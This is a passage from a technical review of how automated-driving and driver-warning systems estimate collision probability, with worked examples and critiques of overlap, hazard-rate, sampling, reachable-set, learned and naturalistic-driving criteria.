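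Adding up the overlap probability over time doesn't solve this problem. Integrating it over the first three seconds gives about 0.26 seconds, which is the average time the boxes would spend overlapping, and a slow collision adds more to it than a fast one. Summing over time steps removes the unit but makes the total depend on the number of steps. With a check every tenth of a second, the sum is about 2.6, which can't be a probability.

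Another fix is to use the largest overlap probability at any moment within the horizon, which Altendorfer and Wilkmann call a heuristic. In this example it gives 0.20, which is a third too low. If the software computes the overlap probabilities correctly, the result is exact only when there is some moment at which the vehicles overlap in every future that contains a collision. Otherwise it is too low.

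Some methods treat the time steps as if they were separate throws of a die:

$$P=1-\prod_{k}\bigl(1-P_{\text{overlap}}(t_k)\bigr)$$

If the software checks every 0.6 s, it finds an overlap at 1.2, 2.4 and 3.0 s, and the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.42. If the software checks every 0.1 s, the formula gives more than 0.9. The same futures overlap at 2.4 s and 3.0 s, so the formula counts one possible collision repeatedly.

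### Rectangles and circles

The triple integral for the overlap probability has no simple solution for rectangles, so many programs replace each vehicle with circles. The smallest circle around a car of A's size has a radius of 2.7 m, so the circles around A and B overlap whenever their centres are less than 5.4 m apart. In neighbouring lanes the centres are only 3.6 m apart, so every overtaking manoeuvre would count as a collision. In *MoCCA*, Kern and Birkner (2026) simulated two cars passing with 1.1 m between their sides, and the single-circle method indicated that a collision was certain.

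In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles. This fits the body much better but still overestimates the probability, which they intend because they consider an underestimate worse for safety. They also assign each pair of circles a severity, so that a front-to-side crash can count for more than a rear-end one. The result is the expected severity at one moment, which would reduce to the overlap probability if every crash were equally severe.

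Kern and Birkner use one smaller circle per car and slide it along the car's centre line to the point nearest the other vehicle. This is almost as fast as using a single fixed circle, but it leaves parts of the body uncovered, so it can underestimate the collision probability. They put the largest possible error in the passing test at 49.6%, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in the other car's heading, which is very large for a motorway.

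One proposal is to add a safety margin that depends on the heading uncertainty. For cars of this size, the proposed formula gives a margin of about 4 cm when the standard deviation is 3 degrees and about 41 m when it is 29 degrees. The shortcut is therefore sensible for cars that follow a lane but useless for a vehicle whose heading is nearly unknown.

### Counting the moments of contact

Altendorfer and Wilkmann solve the time problem by counting only the moment when contact begins. They first did this with brute-force simulation. For each trajectory, they drew the other car's relative position, speed and acceleration from the kind of distribution a radar tracker produces. They then moved the car forward with random changes in acceleration until its path crossed the outline of the host vehicle (the car carrying the system), and recorded the time.

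Altendorfer and Wilkmann simulated 3 million trajectories from each of two starting positions. In one, the other car was on average 10 m straight ahead and the gap was closing at 2 m/s. They sorted the crossing times into bins 0.05 s wide, then divided each count by the number of trajectories and by the bin width. This gives a collision probability per second, or probability rate. Unlike the overlap probability, this rate can be integrated over time to give a probability. In this scenario, that probability passed 60% within the first 6 s. The figure depends on the random accelerations they assumed, so it isn't an estimate for real cars at that distance.

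A car can't run millions of trajectories for each of its neighbours, so they also derived a formula, which starts from a very thin strip along A's front bumper. The probability that B is in the strip is the density there multiplied by the strip's thickness. If B is moving inwards at speed $u$, it crosses the strip in a time equal to the thickness divided by $u$. Dividing the probability by this time cancels the thickness, so the probability of entering per second is the density times $u$. Traffic engineers calculate flow in the same way, as cars per kilometre times kilometres per hour. If the density at the bumper is 0.04 per metre and B is closing at 5 m/s, the rate is 0.2 per second, and half a second at that rate adds 0.1 to the collision probability.

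Summing over the width of the bumper and over all closing speeds gives the entry rate for the front:

$$\mu_{\text{front}}(t)=-\int_{y_L}^{y_R}\int_{-\infty}^{0} v\;p_t(x_0,y,v)\,dv\,dy$$

where $x_0$ is the position of the bumper, $y_L$ and $y_R$ are its ends, and $v$ is B's lengthwise speed relative to A. This speed is negative when B is getting closer, which is why there is a minus sign in front. Positive speeds are left out because they belong to paths that cross outwards. The other three sides have matching formulas, and the collision probability between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ satisfies

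$$P_{\text{collision}}\le\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\bigl(\mu_{\text{front}}+\mu_{\text{rear}}+\mu_{\text{left}}+\mu_{\text{right}}\bigr)\,dt$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of inward crossings. It is an upper bound because a path that enters the outline, leaves it and enters again counts twice. In the three-future example, the crossings are 0.10 at 1.1 s and 0.20 at 2.0 s, which add up to the correct 0.30.

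Double entries are rare when vehicles move smoothly. In a run of 10 million trajectories, about 45% crossed the outline within 8 s, and only 0.19% of those crossed it twice, so the bound was almost exact. But if a forecasting model adds fresh random noise to a vehicle's position at every time step, the path can enter and leave the outline repeatedly, and the bound becomes too high.

#### Cost and weak points

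The calculation takes little computation when the forecast is a bell curve. Altendorfer and Wilkmann give an approximation that uses only standard functions and can run on cars' small onboard computers. Their software evaluates it only at selected times, starting near the ordinary TTC, moving outwards in half-second steps and adding finer steps around the peaks. This cut the number of evaluations from 120 to 12 or 13.

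The formula needs the distributions of position and relative speed, and how the two vary together. Many learned forecasts, including the bell curves of Ning and colleagues, contain only positions, so a system would have to derive the speeds separately.

It also treats the other vehicle as a point. Altendorfer and Wilkmann extend it by computing a separate rate for each of the vehicle's four corners. These rates matched their simulations less well, because a corner's position doesn't follow an exact bell curve. Checking only the corners can also miss a collision. If A drives into the middle of a long lorry standing across the road, none of the lorry's corners enters A's outline.

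The rate also describes the distribution of the TTC, a curve showing when contact is most likely to begin. A system can use the curve's peak, its median or the time at which the accumulated probability passes a chosen value. For the car straight ahead, the peak came before the TTC calculated from constant acceleration, so that single TTC would have overstated the time available. More random motion moved the peak earlier still.

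### Weighting the modes

So far, the forecast could be one bell curve. At a taper it will usually have several modes, and the software has to find a collision probability for each and combine them:

$$P_{\text{collision}}=\sum_{m} p^m\,P^m$$

where $p^m$ is the probability of mode $m$ and $P^m$ is the probability of a collision if that mode comes true. Take the original situation, with B still in the closing lane, and suppose A holds its speed. The numbers below are invented but plausible for a three-second horizon:

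| B's mode | Mode probability | Collision probability in this mode | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves over now, ahead of A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Slows and merges behind A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Stays in its lane for now | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The total probability is 0.101, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the least likely mode. A system that used only the most likely mode would report 0.01. Averaging B's positions first would be worse, because the average sideways movement of 0.15 × 3.6 = 0.54 m leaves more than a metre between the cars and would suggest that no collision is possible.

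The accuracy of the collision probability depends on the accuracy of the mode probabilities. If the model assigns "moves over now" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.15 in the same traffic situation, and the difference goes to merging behind, the total collision probability falls to about 0.04. Both forecasts would have the same minFDE.

The software should find the collision probability over the whole horizon within each mode before applying the mode weights, because a driver who is merging now will still be merging half a second later. If a mode with probability 0.15 leads to certain overlap at five time steps, it contributes 0.15 to the total collision probability. If the software instead weights each time step first and then multiplies the probabilities of no collision as though the steps were independent, the result is 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56.

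When both cars have several predicted modes, the sum covers every pair of modes, one from each car. The weight of each pair should come from a joint forecast rather than from multiplying the two cars' separate mode probabilities.

### Sampling whole futures

Monte Carlo sampling avoids most of the mathematics. The software draws a complete future for both vehicles from the forecast, moves their bounding boxes along it and checks whether the boxes ever touch. It repeats this many times, and the estimated collision probability is the share of futures in which they touch. The method works with any forecast that can produce samples and with vehicle outlines of any shape.

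Each sample must be a whole path. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test in which a planner brakes if the estimated probability of coming within 2 m of an obstacle is too high. The software samples 500 trajectories to make the estimate, drawing the mode once per trajectory rather than at each time step. The nine time steps in the test are strongly correlated, so a path that is near the obstacle at one step will probably be near it at the next. Drawing each step separately would lose this correlation and repeat the error of treating the steps like independent throws of a die.

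The main weakness is noise. With $n$ samples and a true probability $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true probability of 5% and 500 samples, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so estimates of 3% or 7% are quite possible. A system with a threshold at 5% could warn in one run and not in the next with the same forecast. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Rare collisions are even harder to estimate. If the true probability is 0.1%, a run of 500 samples contains no collision about 60% of the time. Kern and Birkner count such underestimates as a safety risk.

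The calculation can also be slow. In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, Weiss and Behl (2025) drew 2,000 trajectories for one vehicle and checked each at 128 moments over 6 s, which took 55 ms on a graphics processor. At that rate, a roadside unit that handled 20 pairs one after another would need more than a second, during which A travels over 25 m.

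One remedy is importance sampling, in which the software draws dangerous futures more often and gives each a smaller weight. Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023), in *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, mention earlier work that used it to get a stable estimate sooner. For a warning system, Monte Carlo is probably most useful offline as a reference for checking faster methods, which is how Weiss and Behl used it.

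### Turning overlap into a hazard rate

Weiss and Behl wanted to estimate collision probability fast enough for autonomous racing, where a car that overestimates the risk never overtakes. Their method uses one planned path for the host car and a forecast of its opponent's motion that includes the uncertainty at every moment.

The method first estimates the overlap probability at 24 moments over a 6-second horizon. At each moment, it calculates the probability that each of five points on the opponent's car (the four corners and the centre) lies inside the host car's rectangle. Each probability is an integral of the point's probability density over the rectangle, which the method approximates with Gauss-Legendre cubature, a weighted sum of the density at points on a 12 by 12 grid. It then combines the five probabilities as if the points moved independently, although they belong to one rigid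 car. If two corners each have a probability of 0.2 of being inside, and are always inside together, the probability that at least one is inside is 0.2, but the method gives 0.36.

The next stage turns overlap into a hazard rate $\lambda$, the rate at which collisions occur among futures that haven't collided yet, and integrates it:

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{P_{\text{overlap}}(t)}{1-P_{\text{overlap}}(t)},\qquad P_{\text{collision}}=1-\exp\left(-\int_0^{H}\lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

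The second formula comes from the Poisson process, a standard model of random events that occur at a changing rate. Unlike simple addition, it can't give a probability above 1. Weiss and Behl say that their formula for $\lambda$ is a convenient substitute for the true hazard rate. They chose it because it is zero when overlap is impossible and infinite when overlap is certain.

A test on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game compared the method's estimates with Monte Carlo results. The average error was 6.5 percentage points, and each estimate took 1 ms. The best competing method had an error of 13.5 points. Multiplying the time steps as if they were independent gave an error of 45.0 points, and taking the maximum overlap between enclosing circles gave 47.7. Errors as large as these last two would make the estimates almost useless in close racing, and they show that a method's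 accuracy depends heavily on how it handles time.

#### A missing unit

The hazard rate should be a number per second, but $P/(1-P)$ has no unit, so the estimated collision probability depends on the unit of time. In the three-future example, the formula gives 27% for a three-second horizon if time is in seconds, close to the correct 30%, but 96% if time is in tenths of a second. The estimate also keeps growing for as long as the boxes stay overlapped. With time in seconds, extending the horizon to four seconds raises it to 43%, although no new collision begins after 2.0 s.

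The method may have done well in the test because the overlaps lasted about as long as the formula requires. A slow merge, with two cars side by side for several seconds, could give quite different results. When Weiss and Behl replaced their overlap estimates with much more exact ones from sampling, the error fell only from 0.065 to 0.058, so most of the remaining error came from how the method handles time. The Monte Carlo reference used the same artificial forecast as the method, with a spread that grew from 0.1 m to 1 m around the opponent's recorded path, so the test checked the arithmetic but not whether the forecast was realistic.

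Puphal and colleagues, at the Honda Research Institute, used a similar idea that does have a proper unit. They divide the probability of a collision within a short interval by the length of that interval, which gives a rate per second. They also add an escape rate for everything the drivers might do to get out of trouble. With $r_c$ for the collision rate and $r_0$ for the escape rate, the risk is

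$$R=\int_0^{H} r_c(s)\,\exp\left(-\int_0^{s}\bigl(r_c(s')+r_0\bigr)\,ds'\right)ds$$

The exponential is the probability that neither a collision nor an escape has happened before time $s$. With an escape rate of 0.5 per second, a danger three seconds away counts for 22% of its full weight. This is reasonable for drivers who usually react, but it means that $R$ no longer estimates what will happen if nobody acts, and that its value depends on the assumed escape rate.

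The method needs only a predicted path for each car and a spread that grows with time. Its weak point is the overlap calculation, which treats the cars as points and ignores their size, so the result is only proportional to a probability. Puphal and colleagues report that an earlier version of the method detected crashes at least 1.1 s ahead, compared with 0.8 s for the overlap calculation alone.

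### Spreading probability over a grid

A reachable set contains every position and speed a vehicle could have at a future time, given limits on its acceleration. If A's path stays outside B's reachable set, a collision is impossible. But within two or three seconds B could reach so much of the road that almost any traffic would look dangerous. A stochastic reachable set assigns a probability to each state, so that unlikely movements add little to the collision probability.

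In *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) use a lane-change predictor to compute a reachable set. A recurrent neural network takes two seconds of motion by the vehicle and its neighbours, and estimates the probability that the vehicle will move left, move right or keep its lane. A second network predicts a bell curve of accelerations for each manoeuvre. They trained both networks on drone recordings of German motorways.

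The software divides the vehicle's possible positions and speeds into about half a million states. In steps of 0.4 s, up to 2 s ahead, it uses the predicted accelerations to move probability from each state to others, with 37 million possible transfers. For each step, it adds up the probability in the states where the two cars would overlap, then combines these sums with the product formula.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cut-in. The host car drove at 31 m/s, 15 m behind a car in the next lane moving at 28 m/s. The slower car began to move into the host car's lane at 1 s, and the two collided at about 5 s. The estimated collision probability was 2.0% at 2 s and 20.7% at 2.4 s, about 2.6 s before the crash. An older reachable-set method, which doesn't anticipate lane changes, took 0.8 s longer to pass 20%. Over 33 simulated cut-ins with different speeds, the new method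 passed 20% an average of 0.76 s earlier.

The 0.76 s gain is useful because it is a large part of the time a driver needs to react, and a system that recognises the start of a lane change can plausibly warn sooner. But the size of the gain is uncertain. At 2.4 s, the two-second horizon ended at 4.4 s, before the crash, so the 20.7% referred to collisions earlier than the one that happened. Some of that 20.7% may reflect real uncertainty about how fast the car would move over, but the product formula also inflates it. If the same 5% of futures overlap at four successive steps, the formula gives 18.5%, although the actual probability is 5%.

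All 33 cut-ins also ended in a crash, so they cannot show how often the method raises false alarms. A follow-up by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, addressed this problem by simulating a close cut-in without a crash. The older method's estimated collision probability rose above 40%. The lane-change predictor lowered the peak to 16%, and adding a confidence adjustment lowered it to 3%, below the study's 5% threshold. The adjustment widens the predicted spread of accelerations when the vehicle has recently moved in unexpected ways, and narrows it when the predictions have been good. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single simulated event.

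The follow-up also adds a check before the grid calculation, using a precomputed table of the relative positions and speeds from which the other car could force a crash whatever the host car did. If the current situation isn't in the table, the software skips the probability calculation. This saves computing time and rules out some false alarms.

#### Coarse cells and changing modes

The grid calculation is heavy, and both papers assume a powerful graphics processor to run it fast enough. The cells, 2 m long and 1 m wide, are coarse compared with the 1.6 m sideways gap between A and B. The method mixes the manoeuvres again at every time step without recording which one a vehicle had begun, so some of the probability goes to paths that start a lane change and then drift back for no reason. Both papers also treat the host car's path as known, which suits an automated car with a planned path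 much better than a roadside system watching two human drivers.

### Learning the risk directly

Each of these methods forecasts positions and then computes a probability from them, so errors in the forecast carry over into the probability. Xiong and colleagues instead train a small network, RiskMonitor, to estimate the risk directly. They add it to an end-to-end planner, a large neural network that turns camera images into a planned path, and leave the planner unchanged. RiskMonitor takes as input the planner's internal representations of its own path and of the other road users. A stronger version also uses the predicted distances between them. RiskMonitor outputs one score for the whole horizon of about three seconds, so there are no time steps to combine.

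For training, Xiong and colleagues compared the planned paths with the recorded paths of other road users. A plan counted as a collision if it came within 1.0 m of another road user, as 7 to 8% of the plans did. The score therefore estimates the chance of coming within 1.0 m, not the chance of contact. In lanes narrowed to 2.9 m, two cars like A and B would have 0.9 m between them, so ordinary passing would count as a collision.

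RiskMonitor was tested with four planners on recordings it hadn't trained on. Given one plan that led to a collision and one that didn't, the stronger version ranked the two correctly about 90% of the time. Weighting the modes of the planners' own forecasts, much as in the table above, ranked the pairs correctly only 71 to 76% of the time. The weighting formula is sound, so the difference suggests that the forecasts and mode probabilities going into it were poor.

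A score can rank plans well by risk and still work poorly as an alarm. When Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor missed roughly half of the collision episodes. Its score also isn't necessarily a true probability, because they trained it on sets with a larger share of collisions than real traffic contains. A score of 0.2 may not mean that one in five such plans ends in a collision.

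In a separate test, the alarms triggered the brakes in simulated dangerous scenes. UniAD, one of the planners, collided in 63.9% of the runs without the monitor and in 23.7% with it. A simple rule that braked when the predicted boxes came too close reduced the rate to 33.3%, so most of the benefit didn't require the learned score. All the scenes were designed to be dangerous, so the test couldn't measure needless braking.

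RiskMonitor is small, but it needs access to a planner's internal data and must be retrained for every planner. It is therefore poorly suited to a roadside unit, which has no planner. It also depends on which objects the planner has detected. In the recorded traffic, 11% to 21% of collisions involved an object the planner hadn't detected, and a method that uses only forecasts of detected vehicles would assign those collisions a probability of zero.

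## Criteria learned from normal driving

A score like RiskMonitor's needs to learn from examples of collisions or near-collisions, and real ones are scarce, while recordings of ordinary traffic are plentiful. Jiao's doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, argues that interactions without a collision provide more information for learning collision risk than those that end in one. The idea is that drivers keep a certain distance in each situation, partly to avoid crashes, so a gap that is abnormally small for the situation suggests danger.

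Criteria learned from normal driving could solve a problem with fixed thresholds. A TTC of 3 s can be dangerous between two cars at motorway speed but normal when a driver slows down for an urban junction or makes room for someone to change lanes. Jiao and three colleagues at Delft give these examples in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* and propose a single criterion for all of them. Their method describes the situation, estimates the distribution of gaps that people keep in it, and calculates how extreme the current gap is.

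### From a situation to a distribution of gaps

The description contains the squared speeds of both vehicles, their relative speed and its square, their lengths, the first vehicle's acceleration, and the other vehicle's heading and its direction from the first. Including direction lets one model handle a vehicle ahead, behind or alongside. The description has no information about the road, but the method allows road layout or weather to be added.

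The Delft team assume that the gaps in any one situation follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The share of normal gaps that are shorter than $s$ is then

$$F(s)=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\ln s-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function for calculating areas under a bell curve. No two recorded situations are exactly alike, so the team estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that bases its estimate for a new situation on similar ones in the data. They trained the model on lane changes in highD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways.

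### What the exponent means

The score for a gap $s$ is

$$C(n;s)=\bigl(1-F(s)\bigr)^n$$

The term in brackets is the probability that a randomly chosen interaction in the same situation has a larger gap than $s$. Raising it to the power $n$ gives the probability that $n$ independently chosen interactions all have larger gaps. If that probability is high even for a large $n$, the present gap is very unusual. The number $n$ is called the conflict intensity, and a conflict of intensity 100 is meant to occur about once in 100 interactions of the same kind.

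The system warns when $C$ is above 0.5 for a chosen $n$. At $n=17$, the value the team later selected, this happens when $F(s)$ is below 4.0%, so the criterion flags a gap that is among the shortest 4% for its situation. One can also ask for the highest intensity at which the present gap still counts as a conflict:

$$\hat n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\bigl(1-F(s)\bigr)}$$

The learned criterion can flag the merged cars 4 m apart at 20 m/s, which TTC and DRAC both miss, but whether it does depends on what is normal. The medians and spreads in this table are invented:

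| Situation in the training data | Median gap (m) | $\sigma$ | Share of gaps under 4 m | $C$ at $n=17$ | $\hat n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 20 m/s | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.94 | 189 |
| Crawling in a queue | 5 | 0.4 | 29% | 0.003 | 2 |
| Following at 20 m/s where drivers habitually merge tightly | 6 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.02 | 3 |

The method works as intended in the first two rows. The third row shows its main weakness. The cars are as close and as fast as in the first row, and B could brake as suddenly, but the criterion gives no warning because everyone in the training data drives like this.

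The team call $C$ a conflict probability, but it differs from the collision probability in the previous section. A value of 0.94 means that 17 normal gaps would very probably all be larger than this one, not that 94% of such cases end in a crash.

#### Extreme-value reasoning

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest of many observations. Traffic researchers usually apply this theory differently, fitting the tail of a safety measure such as TTC and extrapolating it to the point of collision to estimate how likely crashes are. Salah and colleagues cite Anis and co-workers, who did this with two-dimensional TTC from automated vehicles' sensors on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) objects that the extrapolation depends on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail's shape.

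The Delft criterion largely avoids this problem at $n=17$, because the shortest 4% of gaps are well represented in a large dataset. The problem remains at high intensities, which are more sensitive to the estimated spread. If the spread in the first row of the table were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the gap that triggers a warning would change only from 7.0 m to 8.3 m, but the intensity of the 4 m gap would rise from 189 to more than 1,000. The team acknowledge that the fast version of Gaussian process regression they used may underestimate the spread, which would make short gaps look rarer than they are.

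### A test on near-crashes

The team tested the criterion on the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded people driving instrumented cars in the United States in the early 2000s. Its event database contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. The team reconstructed the vehicles' paths from radar and accelerometer data and could match 180 events. They kept those that lasted at least 6 s, began with both vehicles moving faster than 3 m/s, and had no braking harder than 1.5 m/s² in the first 3 s. This left 66 near-crashes and four crashes, but they excluded the crashes because the data were less reliable.

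The team counted any warning in the 3 s before the vehicles were closest as a true positive, and any warning in the first 3 s of the event, which they assumed to be safe, as a false positive. For each criterion, they chose the threshold that came nearest to detecting every event with no false positives. They also tested the proportion of stopping distance, which is the gap divided by the distance the following car needs to stop.

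| Criterion | Threshold | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from normal driving | $n=17$ | 63 of 66 (95.45%) | 3 (4.55%) |
| TTC | 4.2 s | 62 (93.94%) | 0 (0%) |
| DRAC | 0.45 m/s² | 61 (92.42%) | 5 (7.58%) |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 0.52 | 38 (57.58%) | 17 (25.76%) |

The learned criterion detected one more near-crash than TTC but raised three more false positives, so it was no better overall. Its performance is still impressive, because it was trained only on German lane changes recorded more than 15 years after the American near-crashes. However, 64 of the 66 events involved the vehicle directly ahead or behind, which is the case TTC and DRAC were designed for. Two involved a vehicle in an adjacent lane and none involved crossing traffic, so the test barely covered the situations where the learned criterion has its main advantage.

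The results probably overstate how well all the criteria perform, because the team chose the thresholds on the same events they used for scoring. The supposedly safe periods also total only 198 s, so TTC's zero false positives are very weak evidence about everyday traffic, especially with such a lenient threshold. If B were already in A's lane, the TTC of 2.0 s and the DRAC of 1.25 m/s² would both be well past the fitted thresholds, although gentle braking would be enough to avoid a collision.

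At these thresholds, the learned criterion typically warned later than TTC and DRAC, and its timing varied less. The team note that warning later could mean fewer distractions for the driver or a missed chance to prevent the crash. They give 1 to 1.3 s as a normal braking response time.

They also argue that the learned criterion should in theory be at least as good as TTC or DRAC, because both are special cases of it. A TTC threshold of 4.2 s, for example, means the gap in metres must be at least 4.2 times the closing speed in metres per second, and a flexible model could learn that rule. However, the model learns which gaps are rare, so it would arrive at the TTC rule only if drivers' habits happened to follow it. Its warnings therefore won't necessarily be better.

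As tested, the criterion uses the present gap rather than a forecast one. It doesn't estimate when a collision would happen or how severe it would be. The team suggest combining it with trajectory prediction. A warning system could do this by applying the same formula to the forecast gap at each time step.

#### The merge that only DRAC flagged

All three main criteria caught 58 of the near-crashes. The learned criterion and DRAC each caught two that the other main criteria missed. One of DRAC's two, trip 8332, is very similar to the situation of A and B. Another vehicle merged into the right lane ahead of the instrumented car, whose driver had to brake to avoid a collision. The TTC never fell below 10.59 s, and the learned score stayed below 0.5.

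The team explain that the model treats the instrumented car's braking as successful prevention, so the gap counted as normal for a car that was already slowing down. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid bothering a driver who is already responding. But the criterion also gave no warning before the driver braked, when one could have helped.

DRAC may have flagged this merge partly because its formula, unlike the two-dimensional TTC used in the study, doesn't check whether the vehicles will touch. If both measures used the same gap and closing speed, a TTC above 10.59 s and a DRAC above 0.45 m/s² would require a closing speed of more than 9.5 m/s and a gap of over 100 m, which is unlikely to be a near-crash. Without that check, DRAC can flag two vehicles whose current paths don't meet, which is useful when one of them is about to change course but will also cause false alarms.

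### Counting conflicts without knowing the answer

The second experiment in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* covered 13,364 motorway lane changes in highD. The team used the thresholds from the near-crash test, $n=17$ for the learned criterion and 4.2 s for TTC, and counted a conflict if either criterion flagged a pair of vehicles for at least one continuous second. They found 750 conflicts in 713 lane changes. The learned criterion alone flagged 665, TTC alone flagged 18, and both flagged 67.

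The team conclude that the learned criterion covers a wider range of conflicts. Some of the 665 probably deserved attention. For example, TTC misses a driver who cuts in a few metres ahead of another at the same speed. In one case that only the learned criterion flagged, a car crossed from the right lane to the middle and then to the left, passing close to a vehicle in the middle lane. The intensity peaked at 494 as the car finished the first lane change.

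But nobody labelled which of the 750 were dangerous, and the criterion would find many conflicts even in very safe traffic. It flags the shortest 4% of gaps for each situation, so a model that fits its training data well will flag about 4% of the moments in that data. It would still flag about 4% if every driver had kept twice the distance and the team had retrained the model. The large count therefore depends heavily on the choice of $n$ and can't show that TTC missed 665 dangerous situations.

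The team also found that the number of conflicts falls roughly as a power law as intensity rises. They consider this a strength because very serious conflicts should be rare but not negligible in number. However, by the same reasoning, a well-fitted model would produce this pattern in any traffic, since the formula for $\hat n$ implies that the share of moments with an intensity above $n$ is about $0.69/n$.

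Labelled events would help, but they have their own bias. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) explains how researchers found the events in SHRP2, a much larger American driving study. They ran a dozen trigger algorithms on 5.5 million trips and checked the results by hand, which gave 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. An algorithm that looks for strong braking had the highest share of valid detections. A close sideways pass in which nobody braked is probably less likely to be included, although a learned criterion is supposed to add events of this kind.

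### Newer versions and an outside test

The Delft team developed the method further in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026). Their generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) replaces Gaussian process regression with a neural network. It still learns a lognormal distribution of spacing for each situation and needs no examples of crashes.

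Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested GSSM against their own score. They used 180 conflict sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, and then crashes from SHRP2. The false-positive rates below are averages over the thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous events. Each lead time is the longest average that a score achieved while at least 90% of its warnings were correct.

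| Score | False-positive rate, 100-Car | False-positive rate, SHRP2 | Lead time, SHRP2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 19.9% | 48.0% | 1.83 |
| GSSM | 17.2% | 23.5% | 2.63 |
| Li and colleagues' score | 2.9% | 14.2% | 5.96 |

On the 100-Car data, GSSM was only slightly better than TTC and slightly worse than two other formula-based measures. On the SHRP2 crashes, GSSM had less than half the false-positive rate of any formula-based measure. This is the best evidence so far that learning from normal driving improves warnings, but the test isn't fully independent because Li and colleagues used vehicle paths that Jiao had helped to reconstruct.

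Li and colleagues object that rare situations can be safe and common ones dangerous. They trained their own score on pairs of moments, one presumably riskier than the other. A moment ranks as riskier if it is closer to a crash, comes from a conflict rather than normal driving, or has a shorter gap, all else being equal. The results support their objection, but the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The 100-Car conflict sequences start at least 4.5 s before impact, and the score's average lead time on them was 4.32 s. Warnings that early suggest that the score may partly reflect the type of recording. Fine-tuning GSSM on such comparisons reduced its false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

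A method can also use normal driving data only to set its warning threshold. In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a predicted collision. If B were already in A's lane, avoiding the collision would take 1.25 m/s² by braking alone, 1.0 m/s² by steering alone, and about 0.92 m/s² with the best combination of the two. They set the warning threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the values found in ordinary traffic. In a replay of 658 real crashes, this gave earlier warnings than TTC, DRAC and several newer formulas, but they don't list GSSM among the measures compared.

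This approach raises an alarm for an unusual gap only if the vehicles are on course to collide. But like TTC, it misses the danger of cars travelling close together at the same speed.

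## How far ahead to predict

Every criterion that uses a forecast needs a prediction horizon. The forecast must extend far enough ahead for a driver to react and brake, but its errors grow with every extra second. The time a driver needs is fairly easy to calculate, but the error a warning system can tolerate is harder to determine because it depends on the road, the criterion and the source of the error.

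### The lead time a driver needs

Suppose one car is closing on another in the same lane at speed $u$. During the driver's reaction time $t_r$, the gap shrinks by $u\,t_r$. The driver then brakes at a constant rate $b$, and the gap shrinks by another $u^2/2b$ before the speeds match, as in the formula for DRAC. The gap at the moment of the warning must be at least the sum of the two. Dividing by $u$ turns that gap into the shortest useful lead time:

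$$L=t_r+\frac{u}{2b}$$

Take a reaction time of 1.3 s, the upper end of the normal range that the Delft team gave, and firm braking at 6 m/s². If B were already in A's lane, A's driver would need 1.3 + 5/12 = 1.7 s. A driver approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s would need 1.3 + 25/12 = 3.4 s, which is 85 m of road. Gentler braking, or a wet road, adds most at high closing speeds:

| Closing speed (m/s) | Lead time, braking at 6 m/s² (s) | Lead time, braking at 3 m/s² (s) |
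|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

Like DRAC, the formula assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. If B is braking at 3 m/s², A's driver needs a gap of 22 m instead of 8.6 m, and the lead time rises from 1.7 s to 2.5 s.

The formula also leaves out the warning system's delay. If B were in A's lane, contact would be 2.0 s away, so only 0.3 s would remain for sensing, forecasting and getting the warning to the driver. A roadside unit with a half-second delay would warn the driver too late. The prediction horizon therefore has to cover the lead time plus the delay, which is about 3.9 s for the queue.

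### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

A formula of the same form appears in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. Such a system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if

$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

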